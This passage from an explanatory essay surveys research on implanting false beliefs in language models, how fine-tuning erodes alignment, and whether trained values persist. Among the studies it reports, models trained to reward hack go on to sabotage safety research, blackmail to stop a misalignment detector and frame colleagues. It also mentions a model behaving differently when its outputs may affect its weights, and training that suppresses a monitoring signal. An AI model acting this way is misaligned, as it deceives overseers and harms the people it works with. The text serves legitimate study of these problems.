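To test how far a belief generalises, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake belief, they asked for code for a smart oven, advice on heat safety in commercial bakeries, and a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of reasonable guesses) of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Baking temperature affects that spending indirectly, because an oven's working life depends partly on how hot it runs. Someone who thinks cakes need 450°F should therefore budget for more repairs. In a sample answer, the model trained on the documents used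 the false temperature in its estimate. In another model, the false law of gravity affected an estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Synthetic documents and prompting did well on such tasks, though less well with egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often changed one aspect of a story without producing a coherent belief, so a model might repeat the new fact and then reason from the old one.

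Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out answers it found ambiguous. This can make a method look better than it is. If 40 of 100 answers fit the false fact, 10 fit the true one and 50 are ambiguous, the score is 80%. The ranking of the three methods is therefore more reliable than any single score.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. More varied documents hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but they greatly improved the indirect reasoning. A model can learn to recite an oven temperature from paraphrases of a single text, but it seems to need to see the temperature in many settings before it can use it in a repair budget.

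### Four rounds of argument

A belief can guide action before anyone questions it, as when Santayana's child reaches for the moon, and still collapse at the first challenge. So the researchers also tried to talk the models out of their implanted beliefs. They told each model that its recent training had taught it something false, and to answer from common sense and first principles. This hardly affected the models trained on documents, but models given the false fact in a prompt gave it up much more often.

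In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. One of the false facts the researchers implanted was that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. They then showed the trained model its own answer, told it that the answer came from another model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The model raised a minor point about whether a ban was still blocked and repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that was given the false story only in its prompt immediately gave the true result.

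The researchers also had Claude argue against each belief for four turns. In the Kansas debate, Claude objected that such a narrow win couldn't have had such sweeping effects. The trained model replied that turnout in conservative rural counties had been unexpectedly high, a detail from the description of the false world. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "indeed problematic".

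This opponent was fairly easy to resist, because it mostly attacked the story's coherence and didn't report the real result. The debate was also much shorter than the conversations of up to twenty turns in which Sokol and colleagues persuaded models to give up plain facts.

The trained models gave up their false beliefs far more often when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth than when they were given arguments. But for most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the falsehood misled the original model about as easily, so the implanted beliefs gave way to evidence roughly as readily as the model's real knowledge did. In this they are like ordinary beliefs, such as that water boils in a heated kettle, and unlike the hinges that determine what can count as evidence.

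Models held egregious beliefs much less firmly. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The researchers also gave models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. Models trained on egregious facts did poorly at defending them in this test, even if they had asserted them in answer to an ordinary question.

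To test whether a model would reject a false belief if it reasoned for longer, the researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and told it to look for contradictions with what else it knew. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken its belief in them. In one answer of nearly 1,000 tokens, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

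The model switched between the true claim and the implanted false one while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the implanted claim was egregiously false and towards the falsehood if the claim was more plausible. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably restore the model's original belief. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question deeply held beliefs, though future training might change that.

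### What probes found inside the model

A model might assert a falsehood while its internal activity still represents the statement as false. To check for this, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activity. They trained the probes on 200 statements about unrelated subjects and then applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most egregious falsehoods, the probes tended to classify the false version as true and the true version as false. But they did the same for the prompted models, which gave up their beliefs when challenged, so passing this test evidently isn't enough to show that a belief is deep.

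The researchers devised a stricter test with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. This let the probe learn whatever specifically distinguishes an implanted falsehood. It caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events set after the training data ended and three of the five set before.

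The probe may not have been detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seemed to rely partly on whether something was normal or unusual. A model could represent a fact as surprising and still believe it. The probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to go round the moon.

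### One model for many falsehoods

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for each set of false facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. Their experiment also tests whether a belief has to be in the weights to be deep.

They generated about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games, and documents that took those facts for granted. Each training example began with a fact in the tag, followed by its document. The loss applied only to the document, so the model learned to continue as though the tagged fact were true. They also included true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary requests without a tag, so that it would still behave normally when there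 was no tag.

The next tests used claims the model had never seen in training. In one, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered Apple's founding in 1995, assumed the year was 2023, and answered 28. It never mentioned that the date came from the prompt.

The researchers counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B did this at a rate of 0.09 before training. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 0.65, and each tenfold increase in facts after that added roughly 0.1, bringing it to 0.86 at 10,000 facts. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16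 after 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

The beliefs weakened when a user pushed back. The user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references contradicted it. After both challenges, the original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%. Models that had learned a single fact from their own set of documents held on to it even more often. So a model can learn to treat a fact in the prompt much like knowledge, but it usually holds the same fact more firmly when the fact is in its weights.

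Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, cast some doubt on the method. After training on 1,000 or more facts, the model acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but only 20% of the time or less without mentioning the prompt, so most of what looked like belief was probably compliance. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that larger models believed facts trained into their weights at least as strongly as smaller models did.

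### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to try to stop the smaller model from mentioning the prompt. An answer got a reward of 1 if it treated the tagged fact as true and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the written reasoning. Otherwise it got 0. After this training, the model kept treating the fact as true despite push-back in 55% of conversations, up from 47%.

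This training makes the belief rate harder to interpret. Mentions of the source were a useful sign that a model was only going along with a fact, because such a model will often write something like "the provided facts state". Training could remove these mentions by making the model treat the fact as its own knowledge, or simply by making it stop mentioning the source, and the reward is the same in both cases.

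Suppose a model acts on the tagged fact in each of 100 answers. In 60 it treats the fact as knowledge, and in the other 40 it merely complies and mentions the tag. The measured belief rate is correctly 60%. If training then removes every mention of the tag and changes nothing else, the measured rate rises to 100%, though the model still merely complies in 40 answers.

The researchers' early attempts show that this risk is real. In one run, the belief rate reached 1.0 while the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing, which left little room to mention a source. They found that 17% of the responses that passed an early version of the reward weren't genuine cases of belief. They fixed these problems and tested the final model on different kinds of questions, but they still warn that a high score may not mean deep belief.

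They therefore used a second measure that the training had not used. A Jacobian lens shows which words the activity in a model's middle layers makes more likely in the output. The researchers counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false" or "mistaken". Just after the original model had read a tagged fact, the average count was 0.534 if the fact was false and 0.007 if it was true. After training on the documents, the counts were 0.013 and 0.010, so there was almost no sign that the model distinguished false facts from true ones.

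But the training also made such words rarer when false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag. The count there fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, though nothing in the training required the model to believe untagged falsehoods. Perhaps the training partly weakened the model's response to falsehood in general. The lens counts are still informative, since after reinforcement learning the model more often gave up facts with higher counts under pressure. There was no such pattern before reinforcement learning.

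### Orrenite and the Ondari River

Implanting a belief can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger used a test from *Grafting* (Nutter et al., 2026) that asks a model whether a named thing is real or fictional and compares the probabilities of the two answers. They matched each of 24 invented names, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, with a real thing of the same kind. The table gives the average probability that the model assigned to "real" for each group.

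| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe tagged facts | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The figures for the models trained on one false fact are averages over 25 such models. These models still accepted real rivers and minerals, but had become much more likely to accept nonexistent ones too. They still classed most famous fictions as fictional, giving places and characters such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader an average probability of only 0.063 of being real. Three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning showed no clear loss, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed the damage.

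One likely cause is that synthetic documents often refer confidently to people and institutions that don't exist. A model trained on 10,000 such documents may learn that an unfamiliar name in a confidently written text usually belongs to something real. The other model's training included ordinary requests answered by the original model, which may have partly protected it from this.

This change in what the models accept by default resembles animal faith more than any single implanted fact does. The training seems to have partly returned the models to the early trust of Wittgenstein's child.

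### Plausibility or fit

The best predictor of whether an implanted fact would take hold was the probability the model gave it beforehand. Slocum and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions before implanting the facts and compared the probabilities of the false and true answers. This comparison accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility predicted the results less well, as Moyal-Sharrock's view of hinges would suggest.

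A graded prior explains this easily. As with the antique recipes, a claim that starts out less probable needs more evidence, and the less plausible facts did need more documents. The model came to believe the plausible ones well within 10,000 documents, while its belief in the egregious ones was still growing at 40,000. The egregious facts also needed more varied documents. One of them was that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip parts of their code. With the amount of training fixed, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the model's belief in this claim from 80% to 50%.

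But the models didn't weigh evidence as a careful reader would. When the researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, belief in the egregious facts fell, but belief in the more plausible ones stayed almost as strong as before. The model could recognise the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no clear difference. This is much more like Hume's custom, in which repetition produces an expectation without an argument, than like Bayesian inference from testimony.

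Instructions to pretend were more effective than warnings at preventing belief. When synthetic chats began with an instruction to act as though the false fact were true, models trained on them did not believe it once the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not what it ordinarily believes. On the persona view, the training would have strengthened a character who holds the belief without affecting the Assistant.

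Wittgenstein's remark that a certainty is "held fast by what lies around it" suggests that a belief's fit with other beliefs matters as well as its prior probability. Some results support this. Making the documents more consistent with the description of the false world strengthened belief much more than making them look realistic. In the Kansas debate, the model defended the false result with other false details it had learned from the same documents.

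The false law of gravity also came with surrounding context, but it conflicted with a lot that the model already knew about orbits, tides and the history of physics. A request to find the mistake in a text brings up those conflicts, while a physics problem may not. This would explain why the model used the law when solving problems but rejected it when criticising a text. A low prior alone explains the difference less well, unless criticising a text simply makes the model's older expectations more influential.

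The two explanations are hard to separate because people rarely write sentences that conflict with everything else they know, so the denial of a well-connected belief will usually have a low prior as well. The egregious group also mixes claims that would disturb very different amounts of other knowledge. For example, the claims that sums have different answers in different places and that cakes bake best at 450°F may both be improbable, but only the first conflicts with beliefs near the centre of what Quine called the web of belief. If it were true, no shop or laboratory could function as we think it does, whereas the claim about cakes would require correcting cookbooks but could leave chemistry much as it is.

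Researchers could test this by choosing pairs of falsehoods that a model initially considers equally probable, one that conflicts with few of its other beliefs and one that conflicts with many. They could then implant each using the same number of equally varied documents. If only the initial probability matters, the two beliefs should be about equally firm. If Wittgenstein is right, the falsehood that conflicts with many beliefs should hold up less often, especially when the model has to compare it with those beliefs.

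## Which commitments survive further training

The researchers who implanted the cake temperature and the false law of gravity stopped training once the beliefs were in place, then argued with the models. Developers usually continue training. A company that adopts a model may fine-tune it on its own documents, and the original developer may train it for more months on code and mathematics.

The reward formula gives the simplest prediction of what this later training does to a commitment. In the earlier example, training raised a model's probability of admitting ignorance, instead of bluffing, from 0.1 to 0.86. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rose by 4, from about −2.2 to 1.8. This rise equals the reward advantage of 1 divided by the beta of 0.25.

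Suppose a second developer starts from this model and prefers confident replies, so bluffing now has the reward advantage of 1. With the same beta, training subtracts 4 from the log-odds. They return to −2.2 and the probability returns to 0.1, the values pretraining had left.

If the formula were complete, a trained disposition would be exactly as easy to remove as it was to add. Nothing in the formula pulls the model towards its pretraining behaviour, which returns here only because the two rewards cancel out. If the second reward were twice as large, the probability would fall to 0.2%, well below its original value.

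### Behaviours that share weights

The formula treats each answer's probability as if developers could adjust it separately, but a network computes all its answers with the same weights. In a tiny model, the log-odds of admitting ignorance might be w + a for questions about sofas and w + b for questions about medicines, with both sums starting at 1.8. A furniture shop then trains the model to sound confident about sofas.

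Gradient descent changes w and a by the same amount because they affect the answers about sofas equally. To lower the log-odds that the model admits ignorance about a sofa by 4, it lowers each by 2. But w also affects the answers about medicines, so their log-odds fall by 2, to −0.2. The probability that the model admits ignorance about a medicine drops from 86% to 45%, though no training example mentioned medicine.

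In a real model, it's hard to tell in advance which behaviours share weights in this way. Most of what researchers know about further training concerns such side effects.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models tend to revert towards their pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity, and their explanation starts from data compression.

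A program that predicts text well can also compress it. With an ideal code, a token takes one bit to store if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the model gave it 1/1,024. Training that lowers the next-token loss therefore shortens the compressed text. Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as one compression scheme for all its training data. If the pretraining text is a thousand times as large as the alignment data (the examples of good behaviour in post-training), the scheme with the shortest total compressed length has to fit the pretraining text first.

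They then add a third dataset, much smaller than the other two, and calculate how the model's fit to those two changes as the third grows. According to their theorem, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates faster than the fit to the pretraining text, by a factor that grows in proportion to k when k is large. Here k is the size of the pretraining text divided by the size of the alignment data.

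Suppose a developer pretrained a model on 10 trillion tokens and aligned it on 10 billion, so that k = 1,000, and take the constant to be 1. If further training raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, it raises the loss on the alignment data by 0.1 bits per token. A typical 100-token passage of pretraining text then loses 0.01 bits and becomes about 0.7% less probable, while a reply of the same length from the alignment data loses 10 bits and becomes about a thousand times less probable.

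Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but if one is a thousand times as stiff as the other, it stretches only a thousandth as far.

The theorem describes a model that learns from all three datasets together, in no particular order. Real models learn from them in sequence, and the latest examples can have an influence far out of proportion to their number. If order didn't matter, alignment data that made up a thousandth of the total would hardly have changed the model. Because the theorem has no order of training, it also gives no way to distinguish a return to earlier behaviour from a move to something new.

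Ji and colleagues also seem to have made a sign error. They define their measure of fit as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse. This doesn't affect the factor of k, but the claim that the fit gets worse depends on the sign, so it has to rest on their experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards pretraining than further away from it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saved a version of each model after each third of the data, and had each version answer new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers to move them forward, and later versions on earlier versions' answers to move them back.

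The training loss was lower for the backward move, from the second version to the first, in all 27 comparisons. With Llama 2 7B and a dataset of general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. In the closest comparison, the two losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. But the two directions used different answers, and some answers are easier to predict, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean an easier move.

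The other experiments reversed the direction of training. The researchers first trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained the models on between 100 and 2,000 negative reviews. They did the same with safe and unsafe conversations.

All the models got worse, as expected, since they were trained to do the opposite. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a rapid return to pretraining behaviour followed by resistance to further change. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because learning often slows over time.

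But the models with the most positive training also fell fastest, and ended up worse than models with less. Under the reward formula, if training subtracts the same amount from two models' log-odds, the one that started higher should stay higher. This result is the paper's best evidence that more than cancellation is involved.

The rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. The researchers found the same pattern when they reversed the order and trained on negative reviews before positive ones, so the rebound isn't specific to bad behaviour.

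### Harmless data

These experiments used a second round of training that opposed the first. Developers more often fine-tune a model on data unrelated to safety. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested this second case with Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. For each example they measured the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly the example would change the weights. They then fine-tuned copies of two models on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways.

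The original Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 2.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The table shows the same rate for the fine-tuned copies, along with their KL divergence, the measure used in the reward formula, from the pretrained and aligned versions.

| Examples in the fine-tuning | Harmful requests that succeeded | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
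| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Training on even random harmless examples made the model about six times as likely to comply with a harmful request. Training on the examples with the largest gradients increased compliance more, and left the model slightly closer to its pretrained version and further from its aligned one. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with success rates of 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, up from 3.2%.

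This supports elasticity only moderately. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients pointed from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones. They found a modest correlation in parts of the final layer (between 0.18 and 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

The examples with large gradients tended to have very short answers, where an assistant would normally write more. The model may therefore have moved towards the pretrained model partly by losing the assistant's wordy format. If caution about harmful requests shares weights with that format, as honesty about medicines did with honesty about sofas, teaching a model to be brief could make it less cautious.

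A model may fall back on older expectations even without further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that safety training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary chats, left gaps for models acting as agents with tools, and that in those gaps the model behaved as it expected an AI in a dramatic story to behave.

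### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Most of the further training discussed so far has been supervised fine-tuning on answers the model did not generate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this with reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

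They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at the same level of skill on the new task. They also tested the models on older abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. The models trained with reinforcement learning did almost as well on these as before, while those fine-tuned to the same level of skill did substantially worse, especially when the new task was mathematics.

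For example, suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning samples the model's answers and makes the right ones more likely. If it keeps only the right ones, the probability of A rises to 6/7 and that of B to 1/7. The new model's KL divergence from the old one is ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36.

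Now suppose that a fine-tuning dataset always gives B as the answer. Fine-tuning pushes B's probability to 1, and the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but the fine-tuned one has moved more than six times as far.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct samples gives the always-correct model that diverges least from the starting model. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches this closest correct model. Real networks don't meet all of those conditions.

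To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and to judge whether a digit was odd or even. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network had many ways to be right. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. Its divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in its weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

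A network fine-tuned on the set of correct labels closest to what it already preferred forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning has no special power to protect old abilities. In a comparison of four training methods on the chemistry questions, learning from the model's own answers reduced forgetting, while penalising wrong answers had little effect.

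Training that strengthens a model's better attempts should favour commitments that nearly all of its answers rely on. If every attempt at a chemistry problem assumes that a flask stays where someone puts it, this training doesn't weaken that assumption. But the models tested were small, and the tests covered only what they could still do, so it is unclear whether their character lasted as well.

### From cheating on tests to blackmail

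Learning from its own answers doesn't protect a model if the nearest answer that earns a reward is a cheat. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that exits before the tests run. Like learning to write insecure code, learning to reward hack can lead to emergent misalignment, a broad change in the model's character.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that found this effect in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals in other situations. The researchers prevented most of this with inoculation prompting, in which a prompt during training tells the model that cheating is acceptable on the task. The model still learns to cheat, but its character changes much less.

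Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests wrong so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. After one pass through the problems, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then measured how the models behaved elsewhere. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a human colleague in order to expand its own role. Together with scores from simulated conversations, these gave an overall misalignment score from 0 to 1. It rose clearly in models that learned to cheat, but not in those that never did. Models that had the inoculating prompt scored about the same as models that hadn't learned to cheat. (A separate replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable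 benefit from such prompts, so they may not work on every model.)

Based on the reward formula alone, we would expect only more cheating on programming problems. The persona view better explains the other changes in behavior, if pretraining text links cheating with untrustworthy characters. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could break that link beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

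The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this opinion in debate and relied on it in related tasks. Researchers had used these same measures of belief depth for facts such as the cake temperature. But after the same reinforcement learning, these models had overall scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. A belief that the model had defended in debate therefore didn't control the effects of later training.

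By contrast, the researchers could create a new link. They trained the model on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When this model learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences far more often in its moral judgements, though learning to cheat without the documents made little difference. Perhaps 200 million tokens are enough to add an association but too few to override one that pretraining built from vastly more text. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, and they note that reward hacking may be unusually closely tied to ideas of bad character.

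### Values in the pretraining text

If the associations that pretraining creates are so durable, developers might do better to instill good values during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about an AI in a high-stakes situation, with the AI behaving well in one version and badly in the other.

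They then described such situations to the models and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action. "Article" questions covered the same situations as the synthetic documents, while "textbook" questions covered others. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
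| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still had an advantage afterward. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

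But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the model kept its familiarity with the subject, and later training could put it to good use.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar result in a stronger model. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about either good or bad AI. They then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

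On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In more realistic chats, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as a model that had read neither. In tests of models working as agents, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaved.

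Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. These cut the rate of blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19%, though none of this material was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so the result doesn't show whether the values would survive training that worked against them.

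The early documents can also affect what a model learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Reinforcement learning can instil broad dispositions too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that training on beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the areas it covered, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A capable model may also act to preserve its own dispositions, for example by behaving differently when it expects its answers to affect its weights.

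### A shipping charter and 164 examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training opposes the earlier values. They wrote documents about an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. In some documents, the AI follows a charter that favours qualified crews with fewer recent voyages and never mentions cost. In others, it picks the cheapest crew.

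The researchers trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and another on the same amount about profit. After general training as an assistant, each version learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two led to different choices in later tests, the documents determined which one each version usually followed. The version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

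The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter version now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. But the charter version still knew the rules, recited them and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, so a test that only asked about its values would have missed the change.

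The 164 examples were few compared with the 190 million tokens whose effect they overturned, but they were the only ones in that training that bore on the choice between the two motives. The other 8,028 fitted both equally well. A fall from 90% to 13% is a change of about 4.1 in log-odds, almost the same as in the bluffing example. If the 164 examples contributed equally, each multiplied the odds against the charter by about 1.025. A human clerk who saw the cheaper crew chosen 164 times, and never saw the charter put ahead of price, might well draw the same conclusion.

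The documents also had only limited influence on rules that the later training never demonstrated. In another test, all the examples followed the charter, but two of its seven rules didn't apply to any of them. The model followed those two rules in 53% of cases if it had been trained on the documents about the charter and in 19% if it hadn't. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence in another way. With a newer Gemma model, reading about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The rewarded choices again fitted both motives. A version that reasoned first had lost most of its tendency to act on the charter, though it could still recall it. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose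 the cheaper crew.

Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model for each condition, on a simple and artificial task, and they expect that leading developers have better methods. Even so, their results fit the others in that early values mostly lasted where later training agreed with them or left the matter open, and gave way where it directly opposed them.

### What later training pushes against

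This may be why a model's character seems easier to change than its basic picture of the world. Every reply has a tone and shows more or less caution, so almost any new dataset shifts a model's character. Hardly any dataset contradicts the expectation that objects stay where people leave them. Training on the furniture shop's old replies may teach a model to bluff, but it also reinforces the expectation that a sofa delivered on Monday will still be in the living room on Tuesday, because the replies rely on it.

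Nobody in these studies tried to train such an expectation away, so its survival is partly an inference. Shenfeld and colleagues included two tests of everyday common sense among their tests of older abilities, but their main comparison combined these with tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge and programming, so it doesn't show whether common sense outlasts the rest. The evidence about particular facts is better, because researchers have deliberately replaced them by training models on synthetic documents.

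| Commitment | What further training does to it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nothing, unless developers build a different network. Other sources of inductive bias, such as weight decay, can change. | Certain for the design itself, but nobody has measured how much bias it contributes in a large trained model. |
| Basic world knowledge | It probably lasts, because later text and successful answers keep relying on it. | Mostly indirect. The most implausible false claims are harder to implant than plausible ones. |
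| Peripheral facts | Enough varied documents can replace them, and fine-tuning on an unrelated task can weaken general knowledge. | Good for deliberate changes to single facts. In small models, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. |
| Character | It can shift quickly, even after harmless or narrow training. Values from earlier documents sometimes last, but a few opposing examples can reverse them. | Many experiments with mixed results, mostly on small or older models. |

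## Whether a commitment that can be edited still needs no reasons

The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that people don't have to justify trusting experience or believing in physical objects because they can't give these commitments up, which makes it pointless to ask for reasons. But developers can make a model give up many of its commitments, sometimes with a few hundred training examples. If Strawson's explanation is right, those commitments may need reasons.

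### Doubts that make no difference

In *Scepticism and Naturalism* (1985), Strawson first considers several replies to the sceptic who asks how we know that physical objects exist. He thinks they all fail. For example, Moore merely insisted that he had hands, and Quine changed the subject to the scientific question of how people come to believe in objects.

Strawson proposes to set aside the sceptic's challenge rather than answer it, an idea he credits to Hume and Wittgenstein. On his reading, both held that belief in physical objects and trust in induction have no grounds and aren't open to serious doubt. He thinks the right response to the sceptic is to point out that the doubt is "idle, unreal, a pretense", and that arguing against it would be just as idle.

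Fogelman (2022) reconstructs the reasoning in *Beyond Doubt, Beyond Justification*. Asking for reasons is serious only if the answer could affect whether someone holds the belief. When a detective asks why her colleague suspects the gardener, a bad answer may lead them to drop the suspicion. But no answer would make anybody start or stop believing in tables. Fogelman compares this belief to breathing. A biologist can explain why we breathe, but nobody starts breathing because of the explanation.

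In Strawson's view, nature commits us to learning from experience, and we still need reason to work out how to do it well. A doctor can't help treating past cases as a guide to future ones, but she can learn that eight patients are too few to show that a drug works.

Fogelman objects that a request for reasons can be serious even if it changes nobody's mind. Russell and Whitehead proved that 1 + 1 = 2, though no one doubted it, because they wanted to show that mathematics reduces to logic. In the same way, a good reason to believe in physical objects would show that the sceptic was wrong about what we can know, even if everyone went on believing in tables as before. This seems right. Strawson shows at most that we don't need a reason to keep believing, and we might still need one for the belief to be justified.

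### A voice in the dark

Millican (2025), in *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*, suggests that Strawson may also have misread Hume. Millican takes Hume's remark in the *Enquiry* that "Nature is always too strong for principle" as an aside. Hume's main objection to extreme scepticism is that "no durable good" can come of it. If everyone stopped trusting experience, they would stop acting and die. The sceptic can't promise any benefit in return, since that would mean predicting from experience. This argument would work even if people could choose to become sceptics. On Millican's reading, Hume lets us trust our faculties by default until experience shows that they are defective.

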